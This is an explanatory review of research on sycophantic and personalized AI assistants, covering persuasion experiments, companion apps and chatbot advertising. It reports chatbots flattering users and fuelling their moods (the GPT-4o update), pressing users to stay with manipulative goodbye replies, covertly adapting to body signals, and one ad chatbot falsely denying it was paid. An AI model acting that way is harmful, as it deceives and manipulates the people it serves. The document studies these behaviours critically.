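The researchers also had two copies of Qwen3 argue for ten rounds. Giving the defending copy a profile of its opponent didn't significantly change how often it abandoned its position. It gave in more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, using details invented to fit the profile. It also gave in more often when it was supporting a person's long-term goal and the opponent kept pressing for what the person wanted right now. Personal experience can be a good reason to change your mind, particularly about what suits the person who had it, so not every reversal was sycophantic. But people naturally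 bring up their own experience when they argue with an assistant about their lives, and an assistant that gives in too easily will help them least when they are talking themselves into something.

### The update that people noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Within days, users complained that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", so it was going along with people's moods as well as their opinions.

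The update went to everyone, but a model that agrees with each user gives different answers to people who disagree with each other. If Dana and her sister had both asked it about the birthday, it might have told each of them that she was right.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to the company's training and its instructions to the model. It also said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. That is a fair point about tone, since some people like warmth and others find it grating, but it is a poor argument for letting people choose how much the assistant agrees with them, because Dana's taste in personalities has no bearing on whether her sister deserves another chance. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies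 develop and train models.

The episode shows that people can notice sycophancy and get a company to act on it quickly. But this sycophancy was easy to spot, like that of the chatbot full of praise that reminded one of Sun and Wang's participants of a yes man. People had no obvious reason to complain when the same model simply agreed with them without effusive praise.

A company that responds to such complaints by removing the praise may leave the agreement in place, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that people would find the agreement more convincing without the praise. Dana might dismiss "You're so right, she doesn't deserve you!" but would be less likely to question "Given the pattern you describe, some distance may be reasonable." To find out whether the assistant had weighed the matter, she could open a chat without memory, describe the quarrel as her sister would, and see whose side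 it took.

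## Do personalized assistants change what people believe and do?

People who are sceptical of the manipulation charge think personalization usually doesn't change what people do. Dana's assistant can use her name, mention her break-up and take her side against her sister, and she may still cook what she had planned and ring her sister. In the sceptics' view, an assistant persuades people through the facts and arguments it gives them, people warm to it because they keep talking to it, and personal cues add little to either effect.

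They have good reasons to think so. Tailoring a message helps only if different people need different messages. If the best argument for a meal kit, for both Dana and her sister, is that it costs $4 and takes ten minutes, the assistant gains nothing by knowing which of them it is talking to. When people do differ, they often say so. Dana can tell an assistant with no memory that she hates chopping onions, and it can use that in its next message. Stored information may also be wrong or out of date, and then a tailored message may suit her less well than one written for everybody.

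If the sceptics are right, the same persuader should do about equally well with and without personal information. This is fairly easy to test, but some of the best-known results come from other comparisons.

### What the 81% figure measures

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages about products, politics and health to suit people's personality or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found the tailored messages more persuasive than untailored ones and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues report in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) that the four studies included 1,788 people in total. Comparing tailored with untailored messages is the right test, but people can admire an argument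 without changing their minds, and those who say they would donate may not do so.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailored arguments in live debates. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

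The paper's headline result is that GPT-4 with these personal details had 81.2% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without them. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information.

Odds are also easy to confuse with probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812, or a probability of 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%. If the starting chance were 20%, the same percentage rise in odds would increase it to about 31%. Dalmiere and colleagues once describe the result as an 81.2% increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization", although elsewhere they correctly say the comparison was with a human who had no personal data.

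Here are the results for each kind of opponent, all compared with a human who had no details:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% (not significant) |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% (not significant) |

To find out what the details added, we have to compare GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The first two rows aren't enough, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, relied on that difference when it concluded that personalization was "crucial", because GPT-4 beat humans significantly only when it had the details. The review used an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024),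 which had 820 participants and gave the rise as 81.7%.

The details raised the odds by 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487), enough to turn an even chance into about 60%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, but in their *Author Correction* (September 2026) they said that they had made a calculation error and that the difference fell short of significance (P = 0.07). The plausible range runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. The best estimate still favours tailoring, but 150 debates for each kind of opponent are too few to distinguish a large benefit from none.

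Pooling studies doesn't settle the matter either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from this same experiment.

### Seventy-seven thousand people

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from three much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

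The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. They gave the model a person's opinion and reasons, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and facts such as age and party, and they had a second model use the same data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did much more:

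| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

When the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as possible, it moved people by 8.3 points. Personal information added about a twentieth as much. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points, so everything the model knew about a person would add about as much as one or two more claims. Picking the most persuasive reply also had a small effect, adding 0.6 points on average when the researchers tried it with leading commercial models.

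In these experiments, a model without personal information could still respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what personal information adds to that conversation. This is a fair test of memory, but it doesn't show that adapting to a person is useless.

The result also shouldn't reassure people who worry about AI persuasion in general. The methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate, and if content is what persuades people, false content can persuade them too. Over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

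*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI, an American think tank. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

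These chatbots all tailored their arguments to the political preferences people had given, and when Lin and colleagues later analysed the conversations, personalization looked like the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included an untailored chatbot. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly. Without that comparison, readers could easily have credited personalization with an effect the chatbot would have had anyway.

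### Ten cents for charity

People can change their opinion in a survey without giving up any money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) looked at what people did with a small amount of money. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

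GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were written for a general audience, and some were tailored to someone unlike the reader. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, liberal, nonreligious woman.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly matched posts raised less. In the second, people gave an average of 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus to a tailored post, 11.1% to a generic one and 11.0% to a wrongly matched one. A tailored post therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per person than a generic one. Because the six posts competed for the same bonus, this gain shows which appeals people preferred to fund, and tailoring every post might not have raised more in total.

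It is unclear why tailoring worked only in the second experiment. Both experiments used the same AI posts, but the second had new human writers. These writers may have been better at tailoring, because they wrote for people like themselves and could win $10 if their posts did well. But Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human posts in how much tailoring helped.

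Asking readers how persuasive they found the posts would not have revealed the gain. In the second experiment, they rated the tailored AI posts 4.93 out of seven for persuasiveness, the generic ones 4.94, and the wrongly matched ones 4.55. By these ratings, tailoring doesn't make an assistant's message more persuasive, and it makes the message less persuasive if the assistant gets the person wrong. For example, if Dana's assistant missed the break-up and pitched the pasta as a cosy dinner for two, it would have done better with a generic recommendation.

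### The assistant that argued with experts

Yazan and colleagues studied a decision people had no prior opinion about, which is closer to how people use assistants than a political debate is. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city, Harborview, which planned to protect itself from floods with automatic barriers. Experts wanted the city to set aside money for the project's risks, leaving less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

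They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Four versions of the assistant made the same arguments in different styles. The first was plain. The second said it would explain things based on the person's background, and used comparisons from their work, studies or hobbies. For example, a nurse might read that the barrier's sensors work like a patient monitor. The third was warm, with emojis and compliments such as "Great question", and the fourth combined this warmth with references to the person's background.

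Afterwards, people could change their decision and their rating:

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Tailored and warm | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made this effect significantly smaller. With both, the effect was closer to the plain assistant's and not significantly different from it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background fit a warm manner but seem odd from an otherwise neutral assistant, though they didn't ask people about this, so it remains a guess.

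Length may explain part of the result. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. But fitting a person's job into an explanation usually takes more words, so this dilution may be part of the effect of tailoring in practice.

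Reliance, meaning whether people followed the assistant's advice, did not differ detectably between the plain and tailored versions. About 70 people in each group had approved the budget at first, which is too few to measure small differences. The gap between versions was six percentage points, give or take about 16, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on decisions in either direction.

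Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the versions either. After talking to the assistant, 57% of the people who had sided with the experts changed their decision, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected the budget changed theirs to approval. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no comparison group without an assistant to check this. Still, this is a large shift for a few minutes of chat about a budget, and it didn't require personal cues.

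A critic of personalization can fairly object that this is a poor imitation of a company's assistant. None of the participants had to live in Harborview. The assistant knew only a participant's job or hobby, and it said it was using that information, which may have sounded like a sales technique. It had no history with the participants, and it did not use what it knew about them to find a better argument.

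### Five days of relationship advice

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues lasted longer and used more personal information. People talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for 15 to 20 minutes, on topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The survey version of the chatbot had information about people's personality, health, work, values and recent life events, the memory version had a record of what they had said in earlier sessions, and the ordinary version had neither.

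The researchers told the chatbot to use what it knew about a person without mentioning it. For someone who liked quiet places, it was supposed to call the library "a good, quiet spot to study." The trial therefore provides little evidence about chatbots that openly mention someone's past. People did notice the tailoring, and rated the memory and survey versions as more personalized by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, respectively.

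The table shows how several outcomes, measured daily, changed with each additional day, and how far the personalized versions differed from the ordinary one after the first session. Figures are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Daily rating | Change per day | Memory, after day one | Survey, after day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19* | −0.07 | +0.15 |
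| Depth of what people shared | +0.12* | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Chatbot's competence | +0.15* | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Appropriateness of its answers | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Readiness to take its advice | +0.08* | −0.35* | −0.41* |

Ratings of usefulness also rose by 0.12 a day, and neither kind of personalization significantly changed that rate. Over the whole trial, closeness rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, far more than the gap between any two versions. This supports the sceptics' claim about repeated contact. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how the ratings would have changed without one. People might have given higher ratings as they got used to the questions.

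At first, personalization made people less willing to take a chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel presumptuous if it seems to know you before you have got to know it. That could explain the result for the survey version, but on the first day the memory version had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalize. People were almost as reluctant to take its advice, so the instructions may have caused most of the drop in both groups, perhaps by making the advice worse or the tone odder.

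The gap narrowed significantly for the survey version, from 0.41 to roughly 0.2 by the last day. Throughout the study, the ordinary chatbot influenced people at least as much as the versions that had information about them, as the plain assistant did in the Harborview experiment.

These are the differences from the ordinary chatbot at the end of the trial:

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
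| Accepting impossible suggestions | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Self-disclosure, by questionnaire | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Creepiness | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Belief in one's own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Liking for the chatbot | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |
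| The same for care | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| The same for friendship | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| The same for sharing intimate information | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Most of these differences are tiny. Every asterisk in the memory and survey columns of both tables comes from an exploratory test, and the researchers didn't correct for how many of these tests they ran, so a few may be due to chance.

The first two rows come from a task in which the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the version with memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions but not significantly more of the impossible ones. If memory made people gullible, they should have accepted more of both. This mildly supports the service view, although impossible uses for a household object may be easier to reject than bad advice about a marriage.

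People reported sharing no more with the memory version than with the ordinary one. But when the researchers counted personal disclosures in the conversations, they found that the number grew faster with memory, by an extra 0.08 standard deviations a day. On average, people made 3.34 disclosures with the memory version and 3.04 with the ordinary one, a difference that just missed significance after correction. These results give some support to the critics' claim that an assistant that remembers people gets them to tell it more, and suggest that people may not realise they are doing so.

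By the end of the trial, participants felt more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from friends (by 0.62), subject experts (0.66) or acquaintances (1.26). The survey version narrowed the gap for experts by 0.29, which remained significant after correction, and may also have narrowed the gap for friends by 0.25. Akbulut and colleagues think that using survey data made the chatbot seem more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person, whereas a friend would remember yesterday's conversation. They didn't test this explanation.

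A longer trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. The researchers randomly assigned 999 people to a chatbot with memory and 997 to one without, for repeated conversations about either their emotional lives or British politics. According to Akbulut and colleagues, memory didn't make the chatbot more appealing or affect people's social or emotional health. But people who used the chatbot with memory were more likely to see it as a friend instead of a tool, and to think that AI is conscious.

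Those beliefs matter to critics such as Krook, who think that false friendship leaves people open to manipulation. But what the chatbot remembered about its users may not have caused the beliefs. Its memory also stored anything it had said about its own identity, so it could present itself as the same character from day to day. A chatbot that forgot its users' lives but stayed consistent about its own identity might have seemed just as much like a friend.

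### Why the results conflict

The experiments tailored their messages in very different ways. Salvi and colleagues supplied demographic facts, Matz and colleagues matched personality, and Yazan and colleagues changed the comparisons but kept the arguments the same. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to a trait shouldn't persuade people who don't care much about that trait. Dana may be 34 without caring about arguments for 34-year-olds. But her nut allergy changes which dinner is good for her, and none of these persuasion experiments tested information that changed the right advice in this way.

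*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of tailoring works best, and by how much, than whether personalization can help, because a persuader who can tailor a message has more options than one who can't. In principle that is right, since a persuader who knows a lot about Dana can always fall back on the generic message. But the persuader has to know when to do so, and the charity posts and the Harborview assistant show that tailoring can do worse than a generic message when the persuader doesn't.

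Whether people notice the tailoring may also matter. In the debates, the researchers told GPT-4 not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, and its style was much the same with and without personal details. Any benefit from personalization probably came from its choice of arguments, which people couldn't easily recognise as tailored. The Harborview assistant told people it was using their background, and it became less persuasive. These results fit the idea that people resist tailoring when they notice it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it. A direct test would give people the same tailored argument with and without a sentence revealing what it was based on.

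Many studies also don't compare a tailored persuader with an untailored version of it. In one well-known experiment, a chatbot discussed people's own conspiracy theories with them, which reduced their belief by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Yazan and colleagues point out that every conversation meant to change people's minds was tailored, so the experiment can't show what tailoring contributed.

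*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people liked AI ads written for their personality about as much as human-written ads (51.1% against 48.9%). In a second experiment, people preferred AI ads that used general techniques, such as appeals to authority, to human-written ads by 59.1% to 40.9%. Both experiments compared AI with human writers, so the larger preference in the second doesn't show that people would prefer a general ad to a personalized one.

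Most of the persuasion experiments involved one message or one short conversation. If a personal cue works by slowly building familiarity, nine minutes is too short to show it. The five-day trial was a better test of this and found little, except that people may have disclosed more. In the longer trial, memory changed how people saw the chatbot. Effects may grow with time, but the two trials also used different chatbots, memories and questions.

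### What no one has tested

No published experiment has used months of someone's real conversations with an assistant to sell that person something. The persuasion studies used short profiles and the longer trials used assistants with memory, but neither group of studies tried to sell anything. Wu and colleagues showed that models will often recommend a sponsored product over a cheaper one, but their study had no real customers. Some researchers have hidden sponsored content in a chatbot's answers, using details the chatbot had just drawn out of people in conversation.

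Researchers could adapt the earlier idea of offering people two equally good meal kits, one sponsored and twice the price. Half the participants would get an assistant that used their stored conversations, and half would get the same assistant without access to those conversations. In some cases the sponsored kit should be the better buy, to test whether memory also helps people choose well.

Recruiting people for such a study is possible, since 87 people have already built profiles from their ChatGPT histories for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It would be harder to imitate a company that keeps learning what works on each customer. Over several months, Dana's assistant might find that she ignores discounts but accepts almost any suggestion late on Sundays, and time its suggestions accordingly. The closest attempt so far is a model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick persuasive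 replies for each person, which added less than a point. But it relied on a short profile and what people wrote in one conversation, and had no record of what had worked on that person before.

Outsiders would struggle to detect small effects even with the right design. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. If a personal cue changed people's compliance by only 0.03 standard deviations, as in the earlier illustration, an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Few academic teams can afford that, but a company with more than a billion users could run the test at any time and would not have to publish the result.

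## Do disclosure, control and unease protect people?

Few outsiders could afford a test that large, so for now people depend mostly on their own reactions. If Dana feels uneasy when her assistant mentions her break-up, she might take that as a reason to be careful with its advice. Companies and regulators can also help by having the assistant explain what it is doing (disclosure) or by giving her settings to change it (control).

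Unease is a good alarm only if people tend to feel it when someone is influencing them unfairly, and not at other times. But they often feel it at other times too. Many people were alarmed when ChatGPT used their names in April 2025, though a name alone probably didn't change any decision. False alarms like this do fairly little harm, since at worst Dana ignores some good advice. A missed alarm is more serious, because she has no reason to look for an influence that doesn't bother her.

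### Recognising a tactic

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, the best-known theory of how people defend themselves against persuasion, Friestad and Wright (1994) argue that people learn over time what sellers want, which tactics they use, and how to respond. For example, Dana knows that a shop assistant who admires her in a jacket would like to sell it to her. Once she sees the compliment as a sales tactic, its meaning changes for her, and she can discount it or walk out.

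Researchers usually divide this knowledge into recognising that something is advertising and understanding that its purpose is to change what people think or do (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*). Dana could see a "Sponsored" label and still not consider how the wording above it is meant to influence her.

If the theory is right, personal cues should often backfire when people notice them and meet no resistance when they don't. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block similarly distinguish influences that people are often unaware of from open attempts to persuade them, which they are more likely to judge using what they know about persuasion. But coping with a tactic doesn't have to mean resisting it. Dana may recognize the shop assistant's tactic and still buy the jacket because it suits her.

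Wariness helps only if there is something to notice. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on gains. The two groups judged a brand much the same when the manipulative intent was obvious, and also when nothing in the message made it stand out. Experience may not help much with AI assistants either. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as including literacy about common marketing tactics. Most people have been flattered by a salesperson, but few have dealt with one who had read months of their private conversations.

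*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of research on the theory, found that people who recognise persuasion usually do more to cope with it and think less of what the marketer did, though the results vary considerably. People who think less of a marketer's actions may still buy, so the theory also needs to be tested on what people do.

### Influence that people don't notice

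Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked ads into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). It inferred details such as users' interests and personality from the conversation, then recommended a matching product wherever one seemed to fit. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Each got either no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. About half of each group used GPT-3.5 and the other half used GPT-4o.

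In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had suggested them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for sources. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness, ahead of the version with no ads.

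Participants' feelings changed once they knew about the advertising. When the researchers asked about ads in chatbots, many called them intrusive or manipulative, and some said they felt tricked. They became uneasy because they were told, so their unease couldn't have warned them while they were reading the answers.

Each version had only about 30 users, and no version had untargeted ads, so we can't tell whether personalization helped the ads go unnoticed. Despite the high ratings, few people visited advertisers, since only seven clicked on any link. OpenAI says it labels ChatGPT's ads and keeps them out of the answers, unlike the design Tang and colleagues tested.

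In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization that people had even less chance of spotting. Twenty-four people recruited through a university wore a virtual reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media.

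In two of the four conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The researchers instructed it to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and say nothing about the signals. In the other two, it got neither the data nor these instructions. The researchers told people about the sensing halfway through, so everyone had one conversation of each kind before they knew and one of each afterwards.

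Before people knew that the chatbot was using their body signals, they rated it 3.75 out of seven for persuasiveness when it had those signals and 2.33 when it didn't. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the chatbot read their emotions correctly. The data came with instructions to read the person and adapt, so the chatbot might have done just as well with someone else's heart rate. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every reply written with both the data and the instructions, but in only 15% of judgements when the model had the instructions alone. So the data did affect the replies, though perhaps by making the chatbot more assertive. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off.

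### Noticing a tactic without resisting it

After people learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. Friestad and Wright's theory would predict this drop.

People's opinions didn't follow the same pattern. Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that this gap was smaller once people knew about the sensing. One participant said that even then, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." If people can't tell which sentences the signals shaped, they can think less of the chatbot but can't discount those sentences in particular.

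This evidence is suggestive at best. The disclosure always came halfway through, so people might have rated the later conversations lower because they were tired of arguing. And with 24 people, the study could easily have missed a real drop in the effect on opinions.

Much larger studies of ordinary advertising show a similar split. Eisend and colleagues pooled 61 papers on telling people that content is sponsored, such as a paid blog post or a product placed in a television programme. Disclosure made people trust the content less, like the brand less and resist persuasion more. But it had no significant effect on whether they intended to buy the product or otherwise favour the brand, and it made them better at recognising the brand later. These results suggest that a label may not stop people buying, although the analysis relied on what people said they intended to do and may have missed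 a small effect.

Recognizing that an ad was written by AI can also reduce its effect without removing it. Meguellati and colleagues found that people were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose an AI-written ad if they correctly identified it as AI. Even after the researchers allowed for this, the AI ads beat the human-written ones.

People can resent a tactic even while it works on them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly with each of six popular apps and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Flourish, a wellness app, never pressed the user to stay. The other five did so in 37% of their replies to the goodbye, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

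The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie sent each of them one of six replies, and they could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies (the neutral one had slightly different wording) and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

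| Reply to the goodbye | Messages people then sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. About a third of the people who wrote back after Jessie "grabbed" them reacted badly, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" Anger helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither.

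Some of this engagement comes from users scolding the chatbot. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. But users stayed for an average of 63 seconds after a reply in which the chatbot described grabbing their arm, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye, and an app that sells advertising can profit from an annoyed user's attention. Such a reply also doesn't fit definitions that require manipulation to be hidden, because it is obvious to the user.

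The promise of "one more thing" is more worrying. It drew by far the most messages. Readers of the replies rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it. They seem to have recognised the tactic and not minded much, although they were not the people who had chatted with Jessie.

None of these replies used personal information, and "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the experiments don't show that familiarity or memory makes people easier to keep in a conversation. An assistant could easily make the line personal, for example by telling Dana it had just thought of something about her sister, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test that.

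A company that relied on complaints to decide which tactics to remove would drop the grabbed arm and keep "one more thing". This could happen without any intent to deceive, because counting complaints and messages would be enough to leave only the tactics that people don't find upsetting.

### Explaining the personalization

If people can't rely on their unease, telling them what is going on could help, but only if they notice the explanation. About half of the people who got labelled ads from Tang and colleagues' chatbot never noticed the "Sponsored" link, and at most four clicked it to find out why they were seeing an ad. One person who clicked was disturbed to find a profile of their character traits.

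Many more people, about 18, tried to deal with the ads by asking the chatbot about them or telling it to stop. This didn't always help, because the GPT-3.5 version struggled to leave the ads out. When one participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, it falsely said no. Tang and colleagues suggest building explanations and ad controls into the conversation. That makes sense if people look for them there, but an assistant that answers a direct question falsely is worse than one that gives no explanation.

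The labels made people less trusting of the chatbot and less inclined to take its suggestions. That may be good for users, but it also gives companies a reason to make their labels easy to overlook.

An explanation can also make an ad more effective, but Kim, Barasz and John (2019) found in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* that the effect depends on how the advertiser got the information. People were less interested in a product when the explanation revealed that a company had tracked them on other websites or inferred something about them. They reacted better when it revealed that the company had used their activity on the same site or something they had said about themselves. If they also trusted the site, such an explanation could increase their interest in the product.

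This fits Nissenbaum's theory, since people were judging the route their information had taken. It also helps explain why Krause and Groeppel-Klein's infographic, which revealed eavesdropping, made ads creepier. By the same reasoning, Dana should be comfortable with "because you told me you're allergic to nuts" and less comfortable with "because your receipts suggest you now eat alone".

Disclosure of this kind is useful because it gives companies a reason to change any data use they can't explain without driving customers away. But the explanation covers only where the information came from. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on a meal kit and recommends it to Dana because she said she hates cooking for one. Since the data came from her, the explanation could make her more willing to buy the kit, even if it is overpriced. To judge the recommendation, she also needs to know about the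 commission.

The effect of a warning may also fade. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled research on the "sleeper effect", in which people discount a message at first because of a warning, such as learning that its source isn't credible, but become more persuaded over time. This happened when both the arguments and the warning had made a strong first impression, and the increase in persuasion was larger when the warning came after the message. The research wasn't about AI assistants, but it is a reason to put "Sponsored" before a recommendation instead of after it. If the label comes after, Dana may remember next week that the kit saves time but forget that someone paid the assistant's maker to recommend it.

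### Settings that reassure people

Control seems a better remedy than disclosure, because Dana can do something with it. It can also benefit advertisers. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) analysed a charity's ads on Facebook. The charity showed some users a generic ad and others an ad that mentioned something from their profile, such as a celebrity they liked. Partway through, Facebook happened to give all its users more control over their personal information.

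Before the change, the personalized ads did not do particularly well. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on them, while ads that didn't use such personal details did no better than before. The increase was larger for ads that used more unusual private information. Facebook had not changed how advertisers could use people's data.

The charity chose at random who saw which ad text, but the new settings reached everyone at once, so something else around that time could have contributed. It would have to have affected personalized ads and not the others, so Tucker's explanation is the most plausible. Her explanation also fits the later experiment in which patients liked an AI doctor's small talk only if they had a privacy choice.

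In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of control that could prevent real harm. They asked 450 Americans for personal information, including things the participants wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat about work or a family holiday. Some agents had all the information, some had only the parts that weren't sensitive, and some had none.

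The researchers also varied how much the agent did by itself. One version needed the person's approval for every message, and another sent every message without approval. A third sent most messages itself but stopped for approval when a separate model detected something sensitive.

People were more worried about privacy, and trusted the agent less, when it had all of their information. Both effects were smaller with the version that asked only when it detected a risk. People also felt more in control of that version than of the one that always asked, although they had less control over it. Zhang and colleagues think constant requests for approval may wear people out.

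They also checked whether people had noticed the agent giving away sensitive information, which is much more useful than only asking how people felt. When the agent asked only if it detected a risk, 68% of users identified the leaks correctly, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. Each version had at most 150 users, so these gaps could be due to chance.

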